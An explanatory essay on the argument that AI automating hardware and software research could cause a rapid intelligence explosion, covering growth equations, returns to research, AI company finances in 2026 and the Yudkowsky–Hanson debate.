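# Accelerating self-improvement in hardware and software as an argument for a rapid intelligence explosion

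## The argument and its premises

An intelligence explosion is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems speed up AI development so much that advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. The phrase comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

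For decades, the possibility of an intelligence explosion was mostly a subject for speculation. In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) presented it to policymakers as an urgent matter. The 22 researchers who wrote the paper include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Good's paragraph leaves a good deal out, notably where the resources come from and why each round of improvement should speed the next. In full, the argument has four premises:

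1. Money, chips and research effort gather around processes that improve machines.
2. Machines come to do more and more of the improving themselves.
3. Each improvement in hardware or software makes the next one come sooner, or makes it larger, even though improvements get harder to find.
4. The hardware loop and the software loop strengthen each other.

Therefore machine intelligence improves at a steadily rising pace, and the rise is fast.

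In the hardware loop, better AI helps design better chips or build more of them, and these chips run better AI. In the software loop, better AI finds better algorithms and training methods, which yield better AI on the same chips. An economic loop supports both, because better AI raises income, which pays for more chips and research.

Arguably, most technologies have some feedback of this sort, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Better computer chips, for example, already power better chip-design tools. AI may differ, according to Chan and colleagues, in how much of the work on the next generation the present generation could do. This is why the argument requires machines to take over the work of improvement, and why it then depends mostly on the claim that each improvement speeds up the next.

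Supporters often add a comparison with biological evolution. Setting out the case for explosive growth in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) writes that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in thinking ability did not require ever longer periods of selection. He calls this version of the point badly oversimplified. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil draws a broader comparison. The comparison with evolution supports the claim that improvements can continue despite rising difficulty, but the argument's four premises do not depend on it. Even if the comparison holds for evolution, supporters still have to show that chips and code behave in the same way.

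### What "steadily rising" can mean

The conclusion is ambiguous, since at least three quite different kinds of growth could pass for steady acceleration.

Under constant acceleration, speed rises by the same amount in every interval. Suppose AI advances by one unit in the first month, two in the second, three in the third, and so on. The total is 78 units after 12 months, 300 after 24 and 1,176 after 48. Doubling the time roughly quadruples the total, so the total grows roughly as the square of time. But the monthly percentage growth rate falls, from 18% in the twelfth month to about 4% in the forty-eighth. Any process that grows at a constant percentage rate, however low, eventually overtakes this one.

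Alternatively, the percentage itself might rise. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of a measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If that pattern continues with monthly compounding, the measure reaches 1.7 times its starting value after three months, 5.8 times after six and about 310 times after twelve, whereas a constant 10% would give 3.1 times after twelve. (Ord's formula for the continuously compounded version, e^(0.05t²) with t in months, gives about 1,340 times at month twelve.) This growth eventually outpaces any exponential, but the value is finite on every date.

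The most extreme possibility is that the generation time, Ord's term for how long one trip round a feedback loop takes, shrinks with each round. Suppose the first round takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, a series that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff applied to faster computers. Infinitely many rounds then fit into four years. Even if each round adds only a fixed amount, the total reaches infinity on a finite date, which Ord calls singular growth. The twentieth round would last about two minutes, so the assumption that each round takes half as long as the last must soon fail for anything that involves training a model or building a chip. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real process to reach infinity. They use such models for the period before limits take effect.

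Evidence for one kind of growth is therefore weak evidence for another. Three months of rising growth rates would fit both Ord's example and the early part of a path to a singularity.

Two papers from September 2026 also define "intelligence explosion" differently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it for years of progress compressed into months or less. A reader could therefore think the papers disagree about the likelihood of the same event when they are describing different events. Progress could also be dangerously fast without continuing to accelerate. Ord points out that a one-off tenfold speed-up, without changing the shape of the curve, would deliver a decade of human-paced progress every year.

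### The research equation

Economists have a compact way to weigh growing effort against growing difficulty. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe technology in general, and several recent models of AI progress start from it:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The symbols mean the following.

- A is the level of technology. In software it usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, that is, how little computation a given level of AI performance requires.
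- dA/dt is the speed at which that level rises.
- L is the amount of research labour at work at one time, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) is the duplication exponent. At λ = 1, twice the researchers make twice the progress. At λ = 0.5 they make only 1.4 times the progress, because they repeat one another's work or get in one another's way.
- β (beta) is the difficulty exponent. It measures how fast further improvements get harder as technology advances, and a higher value means harder.

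Dividing both sides by A turns the speed into a percentage growth rate, δ · L^λ / A^β. The numerator represents effort and the denominator represents difficulty. With a fixed team, growth slows as the technology improves if β is above zero, and if β is 1, each doubling of the technology halves the growth rate. To keep the growth rate constant through a doubling, the team must grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ), which is 2 if the exponents are equal and 4 if β is twice λ. Technology has nevertheless grown exponentially, which Jones attributed to exponential population growth.

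AI changes this because software can supply the labour. Assume that AI systems do research as well as people can. Then, as Ord explains, the research labour available is the amount of computation (C) multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it, so L = C · A. Doubling the efficiency doubles the workforce. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and, with the chips held fixed, the outcome depends on whether λ is larger than β. The usual shorthand is the returns to research, r = λ/β, which is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. Both versions put the threshold at 1.)

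The table below shows the three cases with invented values. In each, λ is 0.75 and the first doubling of A takes a year.

| β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.19 times | 24.6 years | slowing |
| 0.75 | 1 | the same | 10 years | exponential |
| 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.84 times | 5.2 years | accelerating |

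In the accelerating case, the infinitely many later doublings would all finish by about 6.3 years, so in this equation any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this results from raising A to a fixed power. If the speed of progress were instead proportional to A · log(A), growth would outpace every exponential but never reach infinity. If the model treats progress as separate rounds, reaching infinity requires the time per round to shrink towards zero fast enough, which he thinks is highly unlikely in practice. With a minimum time per round, growth could still be a very fast exponential.

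Cunningham and colleagues use a more modest term, self-sustaining acceleration, for what happens when r exceeds 1. The growth rate rises as the technology improves, while all outside inputs stay fixed. This acceleration may not last, because the exponents can change.

Crossing the threshold also does not determine the pace. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because a small fraction of the neutrons came out late. If all of them had come out promptly, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same factor of 1.0006, because each round would have taken less time.

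The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the same balance more loosely in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his account, the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power (the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving a system) divided by recalcitrance (the system's resistance to being improved). When growth is expressed as a percentage, δ · L^λ corresponds to optimisation power and A^β to recalcitrance. Bostrom's ratio is more general than the equation because it does not require a particular formula for either quantity, but for the same reason it yields no threshold until someone supplies the formulas.

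### Why "unquestionably" does not follow

Good's premises establish that each machine can design a better one, but not how much better or how long the work takes. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, the successor designs one 5% more capable than itself, and the improvement keeps halving with each generation. Every machine then surpasses its designer, as Good requires, and the line never ends, but no machine is ever as much as 22% more capable than the first.

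The argument is missing a premise that the philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence must yield an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that can then be designed. The thesis fails in the halving example, where a 10% gain in intelligence leads to only a further 5% gain. Yudkowsky favours the explosive view, but he describes a reason to expect such failures. For many problems in computer science, each further step in performance requires exponentially more computation. If self-improvement is a problem of that kind, he writes, millions of machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann might accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and the process would fizzle.

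Cunningham and colleagues explicitly direct this criticism at Good's sentence. Even when machines can do all the research, an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs into a bottleneck, an input so hard to replace that its slow growth holds back the whole process. Full automation adds λ to the exponent in the research equation, but it doesn't guarantee that λ is larger than β.

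Part of Good's conclusion still holds. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, the computation available to a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Leading companies employ thousands. In the research equation, a thousandfold increase in labour with λ at 0.5 immediately multiplies the speed of progress by about 32, whatever the value of β. With r below 1, progress would then slow, but AI could far surpass human intelligence before it slowed much. This calculation ignores the chips that researchers need for experiments, so 32 is on the high side.

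### The restatement of September 2026

Chan and colleagues defend a narrower argument than the one with four premises. They focus on a software-driven explosion, in which automating AI research produces the acceleration through software advances alone. In their account, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and this workforce builds better AI systems that enlarge it further.

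The argument starts with software for two reasons. First, AI systems appear to be improving rapidly at AI research, which produces software advances. Second, the software loop is quick, since a developer can put an improved system to work on research almost immediately, whereas hardware improvements usually require years of manufacturing and construction. The argument therefore does not depend on the two loops strengthening each other. Hardware is added at the end as something that could make an explosion more likely.

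They hedge the claim, calling the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they name four frictions: diminishing returns, limits on computation and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow processes such as long training runs. For diminishing returns, they rely on published estimates of r. The central estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty ranges for two of the three research fields include values below 1. They accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI progress reaches computational and physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

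Some of their doubts concern the equation. It is unclear what A should measure, because one advance may let a developer run more copies of a system and another may make each copy more capable, and there is no agreed way to convert between the two. Economists have tested equations of this form against growth of a few percent a year, well below the rates an explosion would involve. Chan and colleagues also say that productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, although they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

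In one note, they describe self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion. This is slightly at odds with their definition, because a single large jump in the workforce, followed by slowly fading growth, could also compress years of progress into months. They concede that an intelligence explosion is tricky to define precisely and leave the task to future work.

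## Why money, chips and research effort gather around self-improving machines

Improvements get harder to find, so even steady progress needs a growing supply of research effort. The argument's first premise is that machines that improve machines will attract that effort, as Kurzweil thinks successful evolutionary processes generally do. Useful AI could earn money to pay for chips and research, and the chips could run AI systems that do research themselves.

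### Revenue that buys chips

A company trains a model and sells access to it. Customers pay because the model does work they would otherwise pay people to do. The company spends the income on chips, electricity and researchers to train a better model, which can do more kinds of work and so earns more. Investors who expect the next model to earn well speed this up by paying for its chips before any of that income arrives.

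Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to publish its accounts before it sold shares in November 2026. *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (Financial Express) reports revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Computing was the largest cost in that half-year, at $8.9 billion, or about 55 cents of every dollar of revenue.

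Investors then put in much more than the business had earned. The share sale raised $81.3 billion and a private placement another $26 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year. For now, the economic loop depends heavily on revenue that investors expect, which makes it faster but also easier to interrupt, since investors can change their minds before customers do.

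Revenue alone is weak evidence for the premise, because any popular product attracts money. It would be stronger evidence if investors were paying for self-improvement in particular, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks they are. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he interprets Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it.

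In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd argues that the price of computing should move towards the value of the work that one more AI worker can do. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rents for about $2 an hour and, he estimates, can run about ten workers with the abilities of GPT-5. If AI could fully replace a remote office worker, he thinks the rental price could rise towards a typical US white-collar wage of about $50 an hour, which would justify building many more chips. Rental prices had historically fallen by about 30% a year, but they rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote, in the first half of 2026, though he did not know whether the rise was temporary.

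### Why output builds machines but not people

For most of history, population and ideas formed a similar loop. More food supported more people, who had more ideas, some of which produced more food. This loop broke down when families in richer societies began to have fewer children. A country that doubles its income today can buy twice as many machines, but it does not get twice as many researchers.

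*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, describes the loop that remains, in which output pays for machines that produce more output, but diminishing returns prevent runaway growth. Economists often assume that doubling the number of machines while keeping the same workers raises output by about 26%. Under that assumption, going from 100 machines to 200 and then to 400 raises output from 100 to 126 and then to 159. The second step costs twice as much as the first but adds only slightly more output, because each worker has more machines to look after.

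This limit weakens if the machines can also do the workers' jobs, because investment can then increase labour as well as equipment. In the extreme case where machines do every job, each doubling of the machines doubles both inputs, so output goes from 100 to 200 to 400. Davidson and colleagues add that some of the new labour can work on better algorithms and chips, although growth becomes explosive only if the feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

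### Chips that do research

As in the research equation, the number of AI workers is the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses them. A company with 100,000 chips, each of which can run ten AI workers, has a million workers. If its researchers halve the computation that each worker needs, the same chips can run two million. If the company then doubles its chips, it can run four million. With a duplication exponent of 0.5, the first doubling of workers would make research 1.4 times as fast, and the two doublings together would make it twice as fast.

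*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the computation available for running AI multiplies by about 2.5 each year and the efficiency of running it by about 10, so the number of AI workers could multiply by 25 each year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The paper describes AI labour as growing more than 500 times faster, comparing annual percentage growth (2,400% against about 4%). The gap is smaller when measured by doubling time. At these rates, AI labour doubles every 2.6 months and human research effort about every 18 years, a ratio of roughly 80.

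The tenfold figure is probably too high for algorithms alone. It rests mainly on the price of using models at least as good as GPT-3.5, which fell from $20 to $0.04 per million tokens (fragments of words) in under three years. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. If chips accounted for Todd's 30% a year, the remaining gain from algorithms would be about sevenfold, and the number of AI workers would grow about 17 times a year. Lower profit margins would reduce that gain further.

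Even so, AI effort growing this fast could go almost unnoticed and then suddenly dominate. Suppose human researchers contribute 100 units of effort and AI contributes one. If human effort grows 4% a year and AI effort grows 25-fold, the total rises from 101 to 129 in the first year and to about 733 in the second. The central step in the Forethought paper's argument is this jump in the growth rate of total effort once AI labour rivals human labour. The example assumes that AI can replace human researchers in all of their work, and that enough computation remains for their experiments. Todd guesses that all the world's computing power could match the output of about 100 million people with GPT-5's abilities, but people with those abilities could not do everything a research team does.

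### How large the inputs are

Anthropic's figures are in its filing, but OpenAI is still private and its revenue figures come from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* carries Bloomberg's account of the third quarter, and The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* covers the position at the end of November. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, most of which goes on chips and data centres. The forecast for 2027 comes from LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

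| Input | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | company filing (The Tech Portal) |
| OpenAI's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | one unnamed person (The Straits Times) |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | unnamed people; Reuters could not verify it (The Standard) |
| Four technology firms' capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | over $210 billion | company results (Fitzgerald) |
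| The same four firms, all of 2026 | $720–740 billion | company plans (Fitzgerald) |
| Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases | about $895 billion | company filing; mostly future payments (The Tech Portal) |
| Large data-centre operators' capital spending, 2027 | up to $1,163 billion | Bank of America forecast (LaC News24) |

Reports of OpenAI's revenue are inconsistent. In late September, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources for a figure of nearly $70 billion. Later reports put annualised revenue at $50 billion in both September and November, which suggests that it had stopped growing. The November figure was nearly 20% below the company's outlook. OpenAI and Anthropic have calculated revenue differently, so adding their figures would be misleading.

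Growth rates are somewhat safer to compare. According to Todd, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual pace of eightfold in early 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI grew by nearly half, an annual pace of about fivefold. That is extremely fast, but close to the pace of 2025. The acceleration early in the year did not last, and Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from more than 140% to 47%.

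Google, Meta and Amazon now spend more cash than their businesses generate. Their combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to about -$45 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Microsoft still had a surplus. Borrowing covers part of the difference. The four firms and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. Anthropic's commitments are about 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, though only $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months.

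Electricity use is harder to estimate, but Todd's guess about the world's computing power allows a rough calculation. At ten workers per chip, 100 million AI workers would need ten million H100s. Each can draw 700 watts, so the chips would use about 7 gigawatts, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors, and servers and cooling would add to this. The result depends on the accuracy of Todd's guess, and companies have installed more chips since he made it.

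### Can the inputs keep growing?

Spending on AI cannot grow faster than the economy forever. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so $740 billion is about 0.6% of it. The four firms' spending in the third quarter was 84% higher than a year earlier. At that rate, their annual spending would pass a tenth of today's world output within five years and all of it in a little over eight. Growth must slow well before then unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Bank of America's forecast already implies slower growth, since its upper figure for 2027 is 57% above the top of the four firms' plans for 2026.

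Physical shortages could arrive sooner. A new data centre needs a power supply and a grid connection, and AI chips need a specialised kind of memory that only a few companies make. More money cannot produce any of these immediately. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, according to Fitzgerald. Investors may also lose patience. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* points out that OpenAI's stalled revenue could make them question whether the planned data centres are worth building. The shortfall does not show that chip orders have fallen.

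Slower growth in inputs would matter because past progress relied on that growth. The Forethought paper estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown 4.5 times a year since 2010, while better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together these amount to 3.8 doublings a year, 2.2 from more computation and 1.6 from better algorithms. If computation stopped growing, progress would fall by more than half even if algorithms kept improving at the same rate. Algorithms might also improve more slowly, because their progress has historically depended on growing computation, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

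The Forethought paper supports the idea of an intelligence explosion but also expects limits. It estimates that the largest training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before power and other constraints stop them. If they grow 4.5-fold a year, that would take about six years, until roughly 2031. If the same growth were spread over a decade and algorithms added a further thousandfold gain, training would improve about fivefold a year, less than half the recent rate.

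Supporters of a software-driven explosion reply that the software loop needs no new chips, as in the first doubling at the company with 100,000 of them. The loop would therefore continue even if chip production halted, provided that the returns to research are high enough. This reply rebuts the claim that an explosion needs ever-rising investment, but it is less convincing as a prediction, because nobody has seen how fast algorithms improve when computation stays fixed for years. The first premise still matters for the software loop because investment in the 2020s determines how many chips there will be when AI becomes able to do the research.

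### One project or many

Resources could gather around AI as a whole without gathering around one project. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Both took seriously the possibility that machine intelligence would transform the economy, but they disagreed about whether a single project could get far ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky thought one project could leave every competitor behind by building an AI that improves its own design, since the AI could use each gain at once to look for the next. Other projects would struggle to copy these gains, because an improvement to one design may not fit another and the leading project need not publish anything. Once the process sustained itself, a lead of weeks or even days might be enough. He also expected deep insights into how minds work to matter more than resources, so a small team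 could succeed first.

Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which seeks investment for a set of tools that all improve one another and promises to outgrow the world economy. He saw little reason to believe such a company, because toolmakers usually do better by trading with specialists than by making everything themselves, and their rivals learn from them. His real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who hoped computer tools would help people build better tools. Engelbart's ideas were very influential, but his team did not leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson also pointed to farming and industry, which both greatly increased growth. Early adopters did well, but the methods spread and no single farm or factory took over. He expected machine intelligence to depend on a vast stock of knowledge built up by many people, and that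 knowledge to spread in much the same way.

The disagreement depends largely on how easily improvements spread between projects and how much a project needs from outsiders. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports Hanson on the second point. Anthropic depends on other companies for chips and data centres. Nearly half of its customers' payments come through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all competitors, according to Nolan. Amazon and Google together held 28.4% of the company after the share sale, as Asianet Newsable reports in *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Nvidia, AMD and the chip manufacturer TSMC also bought shares. If Anthropic's models improve quickly, its suppliers and rivals receive part of the profit. But very few companies can spend this much, so the gains could remain with a small group even if no single project captures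 them all.

The lead has also changed hands. In early 2026, Anthropic seemed as though it might be pulling away, because its Mythos model represented about six months of progress in two on the company's own index of capabilities. Todd thought self-improvement a less plausible explanation than a fluke or an unusually large amount of training computation. By November, The Straits Times reported that OpenAI had regained momentum through competitive models and aggressive price cuts. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2, then had a disappointing debut. A project whose gains compounded as Yudkowsky described should have extended its lead over this period.

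Todd thinks that fierce competition from open models, which anyone can download and run, keeps the price of AI below its value to customers. If so, open models must be close enough to the leading companies' products to be worth using instead, and customers everywhere share in the gains. If the gap between open models and those products stayed small as AI took over more of the research, that would be strong evidence for Hanson, while a rapidly widening gap would support Yudkowsky.

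By Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation, the feedback was still too weak to sustain acceleration when all these observations were made. They therefore do not test what Yudkowsky expected to happen once the feedback was strong enough. Companies currently share their models because customers pay for them. If a model became more valuable as a researcher on its developer's own chips than as a product, the developer would have a reason to stop selling it, and one of the main routes by which Hanson expected gains to spread would close.

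## Faster computers that help design the next ones

If AI systems did the research behind better chips, each new generation of chips would let them think faster, so the next generation would arrive sooner. This is the simplest case of the argument's third premise. It starts from the record of Moore's law, the trend in which chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years for about half a century.

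In the simplest version of the loop, computing speed doubles after every two years of research, counted in the researchers' own time. AI systems that start at human speed need two calendar years for the first doubling. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the ones after that take six months, then three months, and so on. As in the earlier example, these shrinking rounds all fit into four years.

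Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a speed explosion. He quotes a short version from Yudkowsky's 1996 article "Staring at the Singularity", which begins: "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021. The article is now labeled "obsolete", and Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky's later work does not endorse its argument from hardware trends.

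### Solomonoff's own model

People often credit the series to Solomonoff, but his model was different. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when people do all the research. Society then starts spending a fixed sum each year on machines that work as computer scientists:

dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = k · c

Here c is the size of the research community, people and machines combined, with the human community counted as 1. The variable x is the computing power a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. R is yearly spending, scaled so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the human community in one year at the starting price. The constant k is about 0.17, which gives the four-year halving time when only people do the research.

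Machine researchers make computing cheaper, so the same money then buys more of them. Once the machines match the human community, the cost of computing halves every two years. Solomonoff calculated that the research community would become infinite after about 4.6 years if R, which measures the budget, is 1, after 11.1 years if R is 0.1, and after 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget by 99% therefore delays that point by only about 17 years, partly because human researchers keep making the machines cheaper in the meantime.

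He also estimated the model's costs. He guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost perhaps $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on gives the 11-year case. He thought the community could very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, but he didn't expect anything to become infinite, since infinities in science usually mean that the equations no longer apply.

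The machines in this model become more numerous rather than faster, as they do in Yudkowsky's version. Larger teams usually waste some effort, which is why recent models set the duplication exponent at 1 or below. But Solomonoff suspected that a machine with n times the capacity would produce much more than n times the scientific output, because its parts could share ideas in full detail, while human scientists have to put theirs into words.

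### Using computers and running on them

Chip engineers have long used computers to design chips, so the loop arguably already exists. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, tested this with a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers used computers from ten years earlier or ten years in the future. Acknowledging that he had no figures from Intel, he guessed that the time to the next doubling would change from 18 months to 19 with the older computers, or 17 with the future ones. A commenter objected that nobody could design a modern chip without modern computers to simulate it. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old machines together at modest cost, although he allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem.

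If the researchers were themselves software running on the chips, they would work 64 times as fast on chips from six doublings ahead. At 32 times human speed, they would need less than four months to solve a problem that would hold up human engineers for ten years.

But that calculation assumes that experiments speed up along with thinking. Yudkowsky gave his researchers robots and sensors that improve as quickly as the chips. He wrote that otherwise the speed of the sensors and robots would limit progress. He called the scenario unrealistic and thought it missed the more interesting possibility of smarter minds. Hanson replied in the comments that the model leaves out the usual ingredients of even the simplest growth models, and that factors can reinforce one another without growth accelerating.

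### How much faster each generation must be

The loop can reach infinity even if speed doesn't double every time. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the weakest assumption that would still produce this result. In his model, computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their power, and knowledge makes computers more powerful. If computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is only exponential. If it rises as the square of knowledge, both become infinite in a finite time. For total computing power to rise as the square, it is enough that the power of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge.

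Four years later, Moravec (2003) found in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that any exponent above 1 is enough for growth to become infinite in a finite time, although it takes longer as the exponent approaches 1. In his units, this happens at time 1 with an exponent of 2, at time 10 with 1.1 and at time 100 with 1.01.

Ord applies the result to successive generations of machines. Suppose each generation requires the same amount of research and the first takes two years. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the generations take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, and the total time grows without limit. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, they take 2 years, 6 months, under 3 months and so on, and infinitely many generations fit into about 3.3 years.

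Even the linear case produces fast growth. It reaches its millionth generation after about 29 years, with machines a million times as fast as the first. This is ordinary exponential growth with a doubling time of about 17 months. Ord reports that Kurzweil preferred a formula in which growth outpaces any exponential but never becomes infinite, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

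### Rising difficulty

The calculations so far assume that every doubling requires the same amount of research, but in the history of chips the amount has grown. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper counts researchers by dividing semiconductor companies' research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so the figure also includes equipment, expressed as the number of researchers the same money would hire.

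This record gives an estimate of the difficulty exponent. Over about 43 years, density doubled roughly 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Keeping the pace constant therefore took about 15% more effort for each doubling of density, which is about 0.2 doublings of effort. In the research equation, this 0.2 is β divided by λ, so β is about 0.2 if λ is 1. Economic models from 2026 use the same value for chips.

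A β of 0.2 slows the loop only slightly. After each doubling, the researchers think twice as fast but face 15% more work, so the next doubling takes about 0.57 times as long. The first four doublings take 2 years, 14 months, 8 months and 4.5 months, and the infinite series of doublings would take about 4.7 years in total. At a β of 1, the work doubles whenever the speed doubles, so every doubling takes two years.

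| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | End of the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 times | 4.0 years |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.57 times | 4.7 years |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.76 times | 8.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | the same | none |

The historical record gives only the ratio of β to λ, so it fits the table's second and third rows equally well and doesn't determine how long the series would last. A λ near 1 makes sense if chips make each researcher faster, because speeding up a team adds no members who might duplicate one another's work. A lower λ makes sense if chips instead allow more researchers to work at once. Since the mid-2000s, chips have improved mostly by doing more in parallel, while the speed of each step has risen slowly. For a system with a fixed design, this favours more copies over faster ones, and hence the longer series.

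In either case the returns to research are about 5, far above the threshold of 1. The central estimates for software are also above 1, but by much less. If only returns to research mattered, chips would be the stronger route to an intelligence explosion.

The estimate calls for caution because it describes decades of progress by human researchers, and difficulty could rise faster near the limits of silicon. It also omits the cost of building factories. Ord notes that Moore's law has required growing amounts of capital as well as labour. A leading chip factory now costs around $20 billion, and faster researchers do not automatically make it cheaper.

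### A minimum time per round

Designing, making and installing a chip takes time, even for a very fast researcher. Ord therefore treats improvement as a sequence of separate rounds. Write T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on for the times they take, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on for the gains. His theorem says that growth is singular if and only if both of these hold:

- The times add up to a finite number (the Zeno condition).
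- The gains add up without limit (the boundlessness condition).

Each round adds a finite gain, so reaching infinity in a finite period takes infinitely many rounds, all within that period. If they fit, and their combined gains have no upper limit, the total exceeds any given level before the period ends.

If rounds shorten too slowly, growth never reaches infinity in finite time, however large the gain from each round. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A reaches 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after just over two years it is a number with 620 digits. But the total time taken by the rounds grows without limit, so A is finite on every date. In another example, the rounds shorten slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth round adds only 1/n. This growth is singular, but it takes about 101 years to reach infinity, and one year before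 then the total gain is only about 460. Singular growth can therefore be far slower, for almost all of its course, than growth that never becomes infinite.

Any fixed minimum time per round therefore rules out singular growth, however large the gains. Suppose that every round in the simple two-year series must take at least three months. The first four doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, so computing speed has risen 16-fold after 3.75 years. From then on, every doubling takes three months, so speed rises by a factor of 16 each year, compared with about 1.4 before the loop began.

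Speed after ten years depends heavily on the length of the minimum. It is more than 500 million times its starting value with a minimum of three months, 512 times with a minimum of one year, and 32 times with a minimum of two years.

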